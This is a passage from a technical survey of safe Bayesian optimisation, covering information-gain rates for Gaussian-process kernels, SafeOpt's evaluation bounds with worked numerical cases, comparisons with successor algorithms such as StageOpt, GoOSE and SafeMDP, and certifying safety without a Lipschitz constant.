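The toy problem has σ = 0.1, so the determinant for two readings is 101² − (100k)², where k is the kernel value between the two inputs. The table gives the information for this case and a few others.

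| Inputs measured | Information |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 |
| 0 twice | 2.65 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 4.16 |
| −2 and 2 | 4.62 |
| 0, 0.25 and 0.5 | 4.59 |
| −2, 0 and 2 | 6.92 |

On the toy grid, γ_1, γ_2 and γ_3 are therefore 2.31, 4.62 and 6.92. A second reading at the same input adds only 0.34, and a reading at 0.25 adds about 0.4 once the algorithm has measured 0 and 0.5. At first γ_t grows in proportion to t, because the algorithm can take each reading far from the earlier ones. In a bounded region, growth slows as it runs out of such inputs. An unbounded region always has more of them, and *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) notes that γ_t then usually keeps growing linearly.

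### How fast it grows

The simplest case is a kernel whose functions are all combinations of K basic functions. The matrix K_t then has at most K non-zero eigenvalues. If the prior variance is at most 1, they add up to at most t, and the information is largest when they are equal. This gives

γ_t ≤ (K/2) log(1 + t/(Kσ²)).

*A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T \gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) uses this argument for a set of K inputs. The argument works equally well for a linear kernel, where K is the number of coordinates d. For example, in Sui and colleagues' film-recommendation experiment, a linear kernel describes each of 1,682 films by 20 numbers, so K is 20.

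For the kernels that SafeOpt users usually choose, the best current rates come from Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*. Take a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, where a larger ν means smoother functions, and lay a regular grid over the region with M steps along each of its d axes. The function's values on the grid amount to roughly M^d separate facts. A function of norm 1 that is zero at every grid point can reach at most a multiple of M^(−ν) in between, so t readings can detect little beyond those facts. Up to constants, the total is at most

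M^d + (t/σ²) M^(−2ν).

The two terms balance when M is (t/σ²)^(1/(2ν+d)), and their total is then of order (t/σ²)^(d/(2ν+d)). This total bounds the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent features measurable above the noise. Janz and colleagues then convert it into a bound on γ_t of the same order. For the squared-exponential kernel, the part between the grid points shrinks faster than exponentially in M, so a much coarser grid is enough.

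| Kernel | Growth of γ_t with d parameters | Slower than √t? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | log t | Always |
| Squared exponential | (log t)^(d+1) / (log log t)^d | Always |
| Matérn, smoothness ν | t^(d/(2ν+d)) | Only if d < 2ν |

Janz and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for the last two rows, so nobody can improve these rates by more than a constant factor. For the Matérn kernel, Srinivas and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker bound with exponent d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1)). With ν = 3/2 and two parameters, that is 0.67 instead of 0.40. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) reached the current rate up to a logarithmic factor. But its proof assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded, and Janz and colleagues know of nobody who has verified this for either kernel.

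The rates omit constants and can require many evaluations before they apply. With five parameters, the squared-exponential expression (log t)⁶/(log log t)⁵ is larger than √t until t reaches about a trillion.

### Ever finer grids

On a fixed grid, γ_t eventually grows logarithmically, which guarantees a finite t*. This growth starts later on a finer grid. The rates in the table hold for all grids in a bounded region at once, so they describe the limit as the grid gets finer.

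With the usual multipliers, b_t²γ_t grows like γ_t², so it grows more slowly than t only if γ_t grows more slowly than √t. For a Matérn kernel this means d/(2ν+d) < 1/2, or d < 2ν. The correlations of 0.48 and 0.14 given earlier for the drone correspond to ν = 3/2, so the condition holds for two gains (d = 2) but not for three. With three, the product grows as fast as t, and for small ε there may be no waiting time that works for every grid.

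Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt's exploration guarantee conditional on the choice of kernel for this reason.

The limit d < 2ν comes from how the proof sets the regularisation λ. The log-determinant multiplier is valid for any positive λ fixed in advance, and a larger λ makes the multiplier smaller but the posterior variance shrink more slowly. Janz and colleagues' rates depend on t and λ only through t/λ, so one can calculate the best compromise, which for a run of t trials is a λ of order t^(d/(2ν+2d)). The multiplier then stays bounded, and the sum of the posterior variances grows like t^(d/(ν+d)), which is slower than t for every ν and d. Whitehouse and colleagues used this choice of λ to prove that GP-UCB, the optimiser without safety constraints that Srinivas and colleagues introduced, performs well in the long run with Matérn kernels. The same choice works for SafeOpt because the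 rest of the exploration proof only requires a valid band. The drawback is a wider band in short runs, as in the single-input comparison given earlier.

Other ways around the limit suit SafeOpt less well. Vakili and colleagues describe an optimiser that avoids the extra factor of √γ_t in the error bound by taking its readings in independent batches, but SafeOpt updates its candidates after every reading. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) gives a sharper analysis of the information gained from GP-UCB's trials, based on their concentration in certain places. But that result applies to functions drawn from the prior, and SafeOpt also has to keep measuring at the edge of the safe set, far from the optimum.

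### A worked case

Suppose the noise level is σ = 0.1, 50 inputs are reachable, and the user wants an accuracy of ε = 0.1. Let b_t = 3 and γ_t = 5 throughout the run. With C_1 = 1.733, the theorem gives

t* ≈ 51 × 1.733 × 9 × 5 / 0.01 ≈ 398,000.

At five seconds per flight, the drone would have to fly for 23 days without a break. Tokmak and colleagues tuned their pendulum in 20 trials, and Sui and colleagues stopped their experiments after 100 or 300.

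With SafeOpt's original multiplier, the bound requires far more evaluations. For B = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ_t still fixed at 5, the inequality first holds at about 2.4 trillion evaluations, or about 380,000 years of flying.

The figure of 398,000 evaluations assumes 5 units of information and a multiplier of 3, and both are too low. In the toy problem, three well-separated readings already carry more than 5 units, as do about 220 readings of a single input. Even for 5 units, a valid log-determinant multiplier with B = 1 and δ = 0.01 is 5.4. If the grid consists of 50 inputs that the kernel treats as unrelated, Ma and Scarlett's formula gives γ_t ≤ 25 log(1 + 2t). With this bound and a multiplier valid for it, the theorem requires about 6.4 billion evaluations.

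One can also fix the number of evaluations and solve for ε. With b_t = 3 and γ_t = 5, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of 11.5 after 30 evaluations. Under this kernel, a function with norm at most 1 has values between −1 and 1, so any point is within 2 of the optimum and an accuracy of 2 or worse is uninformative. The guarantee becomes informative only at about the thousandth evaluation.

### Where the excess comes from

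Much of the excess comes from allowing a separate window of trials for every reachable input. The additive count derived earlier uses one information total for the whole run, which gives 7,800 evaluations plus one for each of the 50 reachable inputs.

A further reduction comes from measuring information exactly, without the proof's straight-line comparison. In a wide round, where the sampled interval is wider than ε, the posterior standard deviation before the reading is more than ε/(2b_t), so the reading carries more than

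½ log(1 + ε²/(4b_t²σ²))

units of information. The total cannot exceed γ_t. Since b_t never decreases, the number of wide rounds up to round t is less than

2γ_t / log(1 + ε²/(4b_t²σ²)),

which is 365 in the worked case. Adding the 50 possible expansions gives 415.

The 50 is also unnecessary if the algorithm computes intervals at all inputs and repeats the certification step before each trial until the safe set stops growing. In the first round that is not wide, the expanders' intervals are narrow enough to guarantee any remaining expansion, and the repeated step has already made it. So by then the algorithm has certified the whole reachable safe set, however many inputs it contains.

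| Way of counting, with γ_t = 5 | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Theorem with its original multiplier | 2.4 trillion |
| Theorem with b_t = 3 | 398,000 |
| One information total for the run | 7,850 |
| The same, with exact information per reading | 415 |
| The same, with repeated certification | 365 |

The last four rows use the same function, noise and band, and only the last one requires a change to the algorithm.

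The set-size factor also makes the theorem's count depend on how fine the user's grid is. If doubling the resolution of a two-parameter grid raises the number of reachable inputs from 50 to 200, the count rises from 398,000 to 1.57 million, even with b_t and γ_t fixed. If all 10,000 pairs on the drone's grid were reachable, the count would be 78 million. Yet with a smooth kernel, the function has almost the same value at neighbouring inputs on a fine grid, so measuring it at one largely reveals its value at the others.

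A larger set can make the search harder if the kernel treats its inputs as unrelated, because the algorithm then has to measure separately for each step in a chain of certifications. But γ_t already accounts for this difficulty: one reading at each of 50 unrelated inputs gives 115 units of information, against 2.31 for a single reading. Multiplying by the size of the set therefore counts it twice. For 50 unrelated inputs and a valid multiplier, the count with repeated certification is about 2.6 million, which is still very large but about 2,500 times smaller than the theorem's 6.4 billion.

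The bound exceeds the number of readings needed even when there is only one input and nothing to expand. With the valid multiplier, the toy problem needs about 110 readings to narrow the interval at one input to 0.1, but the theorem requires 47,300 for a single window and the exact count gives 1,500. The exact count is still too high because it is calculated as if every wide round supplied only the minimum information, whereas the first reading supplies half of all the information in the first 110.

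### Other analyses without a set-size factor

*Transductive Active Learning* bounds the uncertainty directly. Its rules choose trials within a permitted set S to learn about a set of targets A, some of which may lie outside S. After n trials, the posterior variance at any target in S is at most a constant times γ_A,S(n)/n, where γ_A,S(n) is the most information about A that n readings in S can provide. The bound has no separate term for the number of inputs or targets. When there are few targets, γ_A,S(n) can be much smaller than the ordinary information gain, so the search can finish sooner.

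For a target outside the permitted set, the bound has two parts. One is the variance that would remain even if the algorithm knew the function exactly on the permitted set. The other is a constant times γ_A,S(n)/√n, which shrinks much more slowly than γ_A,S(n)/n. Bounding the squared error requires multiplying the bound by b_n². If the targets are as informative as the whole region, the product tends to zero only if γ_n grows more slowly than the fourth root of n. The drone's kernel fails that condition even with one gain.

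These theorems hold for a fixed permitted set and assume that additional readings bring diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. In a safe search, the permitted set grows as the algorithm certifies inputs. Applying the bound again after each expansion would reintroduce the number of expansions as a factor, unless the proof also carried information over from one stage to the next. The constants are also not explicit, so the theorems give no number to compare with 398,000.

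*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) has a condition very similar to one window of SafeOpt's. It concerns how many measurements a controller needs to collect to guarantee safety, and asks for more than

32 b² L_h² (γ_1 + … + γ_n) / (ε² log(1 + σ⁻²)),

with one information gain for each of n modelled functions and L_h a Lipschitz constant. The size of a reachable set does not enter. But b and the information gains again depend on the number of measurements, so the condition is subject to the same growth limits.

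A geometric argument can replace the information gain. Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees*, bound the posterior variance using the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest trial. If n trials cover the region evenly, the variance for a Matérn kernel falls like n^(−2ν/(2ν+d)), the same rate as γ_n/n. The argument requires trials throughout a box-shaped region, including any unsafe parts. A safe version would have to work on a safe set whose shape nobody knows in advance.

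### How many evaluations any algorithm needs

Ma and Scarlett prove a lower bound for optimisation without safety constraints. It also limits SafeOpt, since a threshold low enough to make every input safe leaves an ordinary optimisation problem. For a run of T readings, they construct a family of functions that each have a peak of height

(σ/4) √(d_T/T)

at a different input, where d_T is an effective dimension. The peaks are so low that T noisy readings can hardly distinguish a randomly chosen function in the family from one that is zero everywhere. The algorithm therefore has little idea where the peak is.

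Ma and Scarlett use this to bound the total shortfall over all trials, but the argument works equally well for the final recommendation. If d_T is at least 4, the recommendation's expected shortfall on the worst function is at least (σ/16)√(d_T/T). An algorithm with an expected shortfall of at most ε for every function therefore needs

T ≥ σ² d_T / (256 ε²).

With ε = σ = 0.1 and an effective dimension of at most 50, the bound requires less than one evaluation, so it cannot show that any particular experiment is too short. It is more informative about how T must grow as ε shrinks. For Matérn kernels, up to logarithmic factors, d_T grows like γ_T and T must be at least of order (1/ε)^(2+d/ν).

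The next table compares this with the guarantees for ν = 3/2, the drone's smoothness. Each entry is the exponent of 1/ε in the number of evaluations. The entries assume arbitrarily fine grids and use the counts without a set-size factor.

| Parameters | SafeOpt, fixed λ | SafeOpt, λ suited to the run | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | No finite guarantee for small ε | 6 | 4 |
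| 4 | No finite guarantee for small ε | 7.33 | 4.67 |

With two gains, halving ε multiplies the guaranteed number of evaluations by 1,024 if λ is fixed, and by about 25 if the user adapts λ to the length of the run. The lower bound rises by a factor of 10. According to Kim, Hong and Lee, a rule that always measures the most uncertain input in the whole region attains the best possible order for the final recommendation, up to logarithmic factors. Narrower confidence bands apply to that rule because it ignores the measured values when it chooses inputs. A safe search has to use those values to certify which inputs it may measure.

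For linear and squared-exponential kernels, SafeOpt's guarantee and the lower bound both scale as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. SafeOpt's guarantee also scales this way for any kernel on a fixed grid once ε is small enough. Halving ε should therefore take about four times as many evaluations in the long run.

### Planning a budget

The theorem guarantees that the search eventually succeeds, and its formula shows how noise, accuracy and the choice of kernel affect how long this takes. But t* is not a useful estimate of how many trials to plan for. The posterior variance gives a better one. It depends only on where the trials take place, so the user can calculate the interval widths for any proposed list of trials before running any of them. The figure of 110 readings for the toy problem comes from such a calculation. During the run, the current widths show how far the search is from its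 stopping condition, so the user never needs to compute t*.

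## How the theorems of the successor algorithms differ

SafeOpt's successors kept its confidence band and safe seed set, but their theorems give different guarantees. SafeOpt-MC, StageOpt and GoOSE all separate the function f to maximise from one or more safety functions. SafeMDP, introduced in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), adapts SafeOpt to a robot that must travel between the places it measures. SGP-UCB, introduced in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020), adds safety to GP-UCB, the optimiser that always tries the input with the highest upper bound.

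Two other approaches use more knowledge about the problem. GoSafe (Baumann and colleagues) and its successor, *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023), monitor each trial as it runs and can interrupt it. M-SafeOpt (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024, *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*) is for problems in which raising one particular input always raises the risk.

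In the table, R̄_ε(S_0) is again the reachable safe set, and regret is the total shortfall of all trials from the benchmark.

| Algorithm | Safety guarantee | Main assumptions | Benchmark | Evaluation bound | Promise about the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Every trial, for a fixed function | Norm bound, Lipschitz constant, safe seeds | Best input in R̄_ε(S_0) | t*, with the set size as a factor | Recommendation within ε |
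| SafeOpt-MC | The same, for all constraints | The same, with one norm bound for all functions together | The same, with all constraints certified | The same, with more information to gather | Recommendation within ε |
| StageOpt | The same | The same, for each function separately | Best input in the set from the first stage | t* for expansion plus Y for optimisation | An input within ζ |
| GoOSE | The same, with any optimiser | The same, plus a deterministic optimiser | Best input in a set between R̄_ε(S_0) and R̄_0(S_0) | At most t* safety measurements | Whatever the optimiser guarantees on that set |
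| SafeMDP | Every state on the route | The same, plus known, deterministic movement | All of R̄_ε(S_0), with routes in and out | t* measurements, but no limit on movements | A complete safe set, no optimum |
| SGP-UCB | Every trial, on average over random functions | Functions drawn from the prior, many varied seeds, no Lipschitz constant | Best input anywhere with a safety margin of ε | Regret bound for T trials | Low average regret |
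| GoSafe and GoSafeOpt | Every moment of every trial | State measurements, limits on motion, backup controllers | Global safe optimum, under conditions | Finite, but no formula | Recommendation within ε |
| M-SafeOpt | Every trial, for a fixed function | Risk rises with one input, whose lowest setting is safe | Global safe optimum | Regret grows more slowly than T | Low average regret |

### Several constraints

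In SafeOpt-MC, an input has to pass the Lipschitz test for every constraint, but different safe inputs can certify it for different constraints. Suppose A and C are seeds two units apart, B is halfway between them, both thresholds are 0 and L is 0.5. The two constraint functions have values 0.65 and 0.1 at A, and 0.1 and 0.65 at C. To certify B for a constraint, a seed needs a value of at least 0.5 for that constraint. A has this for the first constraint and C for the second, so B is reachable, although neither seed could certify it alone.

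Berkenkamp and colleagues change the waiting-time formula in one place, replacing γ_t with γ_(q+1)t because each trial with q constraints returns q + 1 readings. If the kernel treats the functions as unrelated, the total information to gather is roughly the sum of the amounts for each function. With two constraints and 5 units of information per function, the earlier worked case rises from 398,000 evaluations to 1.19 million, even if the multiplier stays at 3. The increase is smaller if the functions are correlated and the kernel reflects this.

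SafeOpt-MC also uses a single accuracy ε for all functions, and it always measures at the point with the widest interval of any function. If performance runs from 0 to 100 and a constraint from 0 to 1, the performance intervals will largely determine where it measures. Users can avoid this by rescaling each function according to the accuracy they need.

### Expansion first, optimisation second

StageOpt deals with the problem of scale by splitting the search in two. The first stage measures only expanders and looks only at the safety intervals. The second runs GP-UCB inside the resulting safe set. Sui and colleagues prove a theorem for each stage, with accuracy ε for safety and ζ for performance. The first theorem has the same form of t* as SafeOpt-MC. The second promises an input within ζ of the best one in the safe set after Y trials, where Y is the smallest number with

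Y ≥ 32 b_Y² γ_Y / ζ².

The formula for the second stage does not include the size of the safe set, because that stage doesn't need to expand the set. With b = 3, γ = 5 and ζ = 0.1, it gives 144,000 trials. The first stage adds another 398,000, so separating the stages does not shorten the guaranteed total. Each theorem also has its own failure probability δ, so both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

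The theorems need two corrections before anyone relies on them. First, they assume that the squared norm is at most B, but their multiplier requires B to bound the norm itself. If B is 0.25, the norm can be as large as 0.5, and the band is too narrow. If B is above 1, the mistake only makes the band wider than necessary. Second, the printed multiplier is for a single function. With n safety functions, each band can fail with probability δ, and dividing δ by n corrects this.

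A more serious problem is how StageOpt defines an expander. In SafeOpt-MC, an input is an expander if it might certify a new input for at least one constraint. In StageOpt, it must be possible for the input to do so for all constraints at once, although the certification rule still allows the evidence for different constraints to come from different inputs. In the example with A, B and C, the second constraint is only 0.1 at A. Once its upper bound there falls below 0.5, A is no longer an expander, and C drops out in the same way. If the intervals are centred on the true values, this happens when they are still about 0.8 wide, but certifying B requires a width of 0.3. The first stage can therefore end without certifying B, even though B is in R̄_0.1(S_0) and the algorithm should certify it according to the theorem. This doesn't happen with SafeOpt-MC's definition, and it cannot happen with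 only one safety function.

### Expansion on request

SafeOpt and StageOpt explore the whole boundary of the safe set, including parts that are irrelevant to the optimum. GoOSE explores only when the optimiser proposes an input that is not yet certified as safe. It keeps a pessimistic set of inputs that the lower bounds certify and an optimistic set of inputs that the upper bounds, minus ε, could still certify. If the proposed input is in the pessimistic set, the optimiser may evaluate it. If it is outside the optimistic set, GoOSE rejects it and the optimiser proposes another. Otherwise, GoOSE takes safety measurements at certified inputs until the proposed input enters the pessimistic set or leaves the optimistic set.

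In the earlier example with five inputs, the values are 1.0, 0.7, 0.55, 1.0 and 1.5, the threshold is 0, L is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. Suppose GoOSE has certified the first three inputs and the optimiser selects the fourth. Certification requires a lower bound of at least 0.5 at the third input, and rejection requires an upper bound below 0.6 there, so an interval no wider than ε always leads to one or the other. An interval from 0.49 to 0.59 leads to rejection, and one from 0.51 to 0.61 leads to certification. Both contain the true value, 0.55, so the noise determines whether the optimiser ever gets access to the last two inputs. GoOSE's theorem therefore uses as its benchmark the best input in some set between R̄_ε(S_0) and R̄_0(S_0), and that set may differ from run to run.

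Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe whatever the optimiser suggests and however exploration is prioritised. They also prove that a deterministic optimiser ends up making the same choices as it would if it were given the final set from the start, apart from at most t* safety measurements. Any guarantee about the output therefore comes from the optimiser, and GoOSE does not improve a poor one. The second result, as stated, does not cover random optimisers such as Thompson sampling.

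The evidence that exploring on request saves trials comes from experiments, not from GoOSE's theorem, whose t* still depends on the size of the reachable set. In 64 simulated tasks on Martian terrain, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to a goal. The comparison used a constant multiplier of 3 and no Lipschitz constant for certification, so it supports the exploration strategy but does not test the theorem.

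### Routes in and out

SafeOpt can jump from any input to any other, but a rover can't, and it may reach a safe place that it cannot safely leave. In the SafeMDP experiments, the safety value of a one-metre step is the height at the start minus the height at the end, and the threshold is −0.47, which corresponds to a climb of 25 degrees. A step down a one-metre drop has a value of 1 and counts as safe, but the step back up has a value of −1, which is below the threshold.

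SafeMDP therefore admits a new state only if it passes three tests:

- The Lipschitz rule certifies it as safe.
- One action leads to it from a state that the algorithm has already admitted.
- A path through certified states leads from it back to the admitted set.

The theorem's reachability operator applies the same tests, so the benchmark set can be much smaller than SafeOpt's for the same safety function. The theorem also requires that the rover can travel between any two seeds without leaving the seed set. The user must also know exactly where each action leads, so the theorem does not cover a rover that might slip sideways.

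The safety guarantee covers every state on the route, including those where the rover takes no measurement. But t* counts only measurements, so the theorem doesn't limit driving distance or battery use. The most informative next measurement may be on the other side of the safe region, and Turchetta and colleagues note that movements typically far outnumber measurements. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an optimum, because the aim is to find the whole safe region.

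On a real terrain model of 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. These runs show why the return test matters, but they don't confirm the theorem's probability because they used a constant multiplier of √2.

### Low regret and a good recommendation

The cumulative regret after T trials is

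R_T = Σ (f* − f(x_t)), summing over t = 1, …, T,

where f* is the benchmark. An algorithm has no regret, in the technical sense, if R_T/T tends to zero. This is a promise about the trials themselves, which SafeOpt's optimality clause does not make. In a clinical trial, regret measures what the participants lose while the search is going on, and the recommendation matters for the patients who come later.

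For GP-UCB, low regret leads to a good recommendation. GP-UCB tries the input with the highest upper bound, which on the good event is at least f*, so that trial falls short of f* by at most the width of its interval. The proof bounds the average width. If this average is at most ζ, at least one trial had an interval no wider than ζ, and its input had a lower bound of at least f* − ζ. The StageOpt theorem guarantees that such an input exists but doesn't give a rule for picking it. SafeOpt's rule of recommending the input with the highest lower bound works here too. Recommending the last input tried would not be enough, since a low average allows some poor trials.

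An algorithm can recommend a good input and still have high regret. In one example, three inputs at positions 0, 2 and 3 have values 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The threshold is 0, L is 0.5, and the first two inputs are seeds. To certify the third input, SafeOpt needs the lower bound at the second to reach 0.5, its true value. In practice the lower bound never reaches 0.5 and the upper bound never falls below it, so the second input remains an expander. The two seeds are almost unrelated under the toy kernel, so SafeOpt keeps their intervals about equally wide by dividing its trials roughly evenly between them. Its average regret therefore approaches 0.25, even though it recommends the best input almost from the start.

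If the second input's value were 0.49, SafeOpt would eventually rule out the third input and stop measuring the second. With the toy problem's noise and a valid multiplier, this would take about 5,000 readings at the second input. On a finite set, SafeOpt's average regret usually falls to zero, but the time this takes grows without limit as the second input's value approaches 0.5, so no useful regret bound can hold for all functions at once.

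Amani and colleagues use a different example to argue that SafeOpt is unsuitable for low regret. They show that if the whole safe set is known and the function is linear, always measuring the most uncertain input cycles through the same inputs. This is true of pure uncertainty sampling, but SafeOpt's regret comes from expansion. In their example, SafeOpt would have no expanders, and it would drop each inferior input once that input's upper bound fell below the best lower bound.

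When GoOSE is combined with GP-UCB, its average regret can approach zero in the long run, because it makes at most t* safety measurements and these add at most a fixed amount to the total regret. That amount may be large. If t* is 398,000 and each measurement could fall short of the optimum by up to 2, the bound on average regret becomes informative only after hundreds of thousands of trials.

### Benchmarks beyond the reachable set

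SGP-UCB's benchmark is the best input whose safety value is at least ε above the threshold h, whether or not a chain of certified inputs leads to it. This is at least as good as SafeOpt's benchmark, except when SafeOpt's benchmark is a seed whose safety value is within ε of the threshold. SGP-UCB first measures randomly chosen seeds, then runs GP-UCB on the inputs whose own lower bounds are above the threshold.

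It can reach across an unsafe gap because the seeds reveal the whole safety function. If the safety function is linear in two coordinates, for example, measurements at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine it everywhere. The necessary length of the first phase depends on how different the seeds are. It is the larger of

8σ² b_T² / (λ₋ ε²) and (8/λ₋) log(d/δ),

where d is the number of independent features, here 2, and λ₋ measures how well the seeds cover all of them. For the two seeds above, λ₋ is 0.5. With σ = ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, 100 candidate inputs and 10,000 trials in total, the first phase takes about 920 trials. If the seeds are (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), λ₋ falls to 0.0025 and the first phase takes more than 200,000, so the whole run has to be longer as well.

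A squared-exponential kernel has infinitely many features. The proof approximates them with a finite number, and the user then needs on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d suitable seeds, where d is now the number of parameters. Few engineers know that many safe settings in advance. In simulations with 100 candidate inputs, SGP-UCB had lower regret than StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC when started from 21 to 25 seeds, but did poorly with 10 or fewer. The safety guarantee is also only Bayesian, and the regret bound holds with probability 1 − 3δ.

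GoSafe and GoSafeOpt also aim for the global safe optimum, but they get extra information by measuring the machine's state during a trial. GoSafeOpt records the states the machine passes through under controllers certified as safe. When it tests an uncertified controller, it lets the trial continue only while the current state is close enough to a recorded one that the certified controller could still take over safely. This requires regular state measurements, a known limit on how far the machine can move between them, known Lipschitz constants, and constraints that depend on the worst moment of a trial rather than on an accumulated total. Even then, Sukhija and colleagues guarantee a recommendation within ε of the global optimum only if the algorithm can at some point reach that optimum from the controllers it has certified. For GoSafe, Baumann and colleagues give a sufficient condition: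 the optimal controller must never drive the machine to the border of the region from which the algorithm has a known way to recover. Neither paper gives a formula for the number of trials. In 20 simulated runs with a robot arm, GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best value from a grid search, while SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's.

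M-SafeOpt has a stronger guarantee because it assumes more about the safety function. Its inputs are pairs (s, x), where s might be the dose of one drug and x the doses of the others. Toxicity g(s, x) must stay at or below h, rises with s, and is acceptable at s = 0 for every x. The safe values of s for each x therefore form an interval starting at 0, so the benchmark can be the global safe optimum. The same structure helps limit how poorly exploratory trials can perform. Losalka and Scarlett assume that, per unit of s, f rises by at most L_f and toxicity rises by at least L′_g. If the confidence intervals for f and g at the edge of the safe range have widths w_f and w_g, the range can extend by at most w_g/L′_g, and f can rise by at most L_f w_g/L′_g over that distance. M-SafeOpt tests the edge only if such a rise could take f above the best lower bound found so far, so the trial falls short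 of that bound by less than w_f + L_f w_g/L′_g. With L_f = 1, L′_g = 0.5 and both widths at 0.1, the limit is 0.3, and it drops to 0.03 when the widths shrink to 0.01. SafeOpt has no such limit, so the expander in the three-input example loses 0.5 every time, however narrow its interval becomes.

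## Certifying safety without the Lipschitz constant

In the drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant L and judged each input by its own confidence interval. Their safe set contains the seeds and every input whose lower bound reaches the threshold:

S_t = S_0 ∪ {x ∈ D : μ_{t−1}(x) − b_t σ_{t−1}(x) ≥ h}.

This is the GP-only safe set, since it needs only the Gaussian process model and the multiplier. With several constraints, an input must pass the test for each one.

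Berkenkamp and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the Lipschitz constant L. First, a suitable L is hard to choose, and a wrong one makes the search too cautious or unsafe. Second, the kernel already describes how quickly the function can change, and they find a kernel more intuitive to specify than a Lipschitz constant. Their rule has since become the usual one. The public SafeOpt library for Python uses no Lipschitz constant and a constant multiplier of 2 by default. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, call the GP-only version "default SafeOpt".

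The safety guarantee still holds without the Lipschitz constant. Lemma 2 in the SafeOpt-MC paper shows that, with a valid multiplier for the confidence band and safe seeds, every trial satisfies every constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows because, if the band contains the true function, any input whose lower bound is at least h also has a true value of at least h. The library's default multiplier of 2 does not meet the lemma's condition.

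The optimality guarantee does not carry over to the modified algorithm. In their first drone paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues still said that this algorithm could find the safely reachable optimum, citing the original SafeOpt paper. A year later they wrote that full exploration is "difficult to prove" for the GP-only rule. Zagorowska and colleagues nevertheless refer readers to Berkenkamp and colleagues for an analysis of the algorithm's convergence.

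### One seed and its neighbour

A small example shows how the two rules differ. Take a squared-exponential kernel with prior standard deviation 1 and length scale 0.2, so that

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2 · 0.2²)).

The grid step is 0.01, the threshold is 0 and the multiplier is 2. The algorithm has measured the single seed so often that its estimate of the value there is almost exact.

The seed and its neighbour have a correlation of 0.99875, so the neighbour's posterior mean is almost the same as the seed's value, and its posterior standard deviation is √(1 − 0.99875²), or about 0.05. Its band extends 0.10 either side of the mean. The table gives the neighbour's guaranteed value under each rule. Certification requires this value to be at least 0.

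| Value at the seed | Lipschitz rule, L = 1 | Lipschitz rule, L = 12 | GP-only rule, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

With a value of 0.08 at the seed, the GP-only rule never certifies the neighbour. More readings of the seed don't help, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the function changes between the two inputs. The bounds are even lower at inputs further away, so the search is stuck at the seed. The Lipschitz rule with L = 1 would certify the neighbour. At 0.11, the GP-only rule certifies the neighbour but the Lipschitz rule with L = 12 does not, so neither rule is always more cautious than the other.

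Around a single well-measured seed, the GP-only rule here behaves like a Lipschitz rule with L = 10. At short distances from the seed, a point's posterior standard deviation is about the prior standard deviation times the distance, divided by the length scale. The implied slope is therefore the multiplier times the ratio of prior standard deviation to length scale, or 2 × 1/0.2 = 10. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention the same ratio when they explain which Lipschitz constant their kernel encodes. A user who drops L therefore still chooses a slope through the kernel and the multiplier.

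The comparison changes once the function has been measured at several inputs, because the model can then use the trend between them. Suppose two seeds, at 0 and 0.01, both have a value of 0.08. If both values are measured without noise, the model's standard deviation at 0.02 is only 0.0035 and the lower bound there is 0.073. The algorithm then easily certifies 0.02, which it could not do from one seed. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 30 readings of each seed are enough to certify 0.02 if they average 0.08. The Lipschitz rule cannot use trends because it works from one certified input at a time.

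On a coarse grid, a valid band can be too wide for the GP-only rule to certify any new input. In the toy problem used throughout, the true value at the seed is 1, the threshold is 0.3 and the nearest input is 0.25 away. With the valid multiplier of 4.72, the GP-only rule could certify that input only if the posterior mean at the seed exceeded 2. This cannot happen while the band is correct, so the search never leaves the seed. With the same band and L = 0.86, the Lipschitz rule certifies both neighbours after one reading of 1.00.

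### The slope condition inside the model

One can still use the kernel distance introduced earlier, d_k(x, x′), to work out which inputs the GP-only rule is sure to certify. In the model, this distance is the prior standard deviation of the difference between the values at x and x′. It is 0.05 for the seed and its neighbour above.

Suppose the band is correct and x is a well-measured input. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and readings can only reduce the model's uncertainty about the difference between the two values. Hence

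σ_t(x′) ≤ σ_t(x) + d_k(x, x′).

The posterior mean at x′ is at most b_t σ_t(x′) below the true value, and the lower bound is another b_t σ_t(x′) below the mean. So the algorithm certifies x′ whenever

f(x′) ≥ h + 2b_t (σ_t(x) + d_k(x, x′)).

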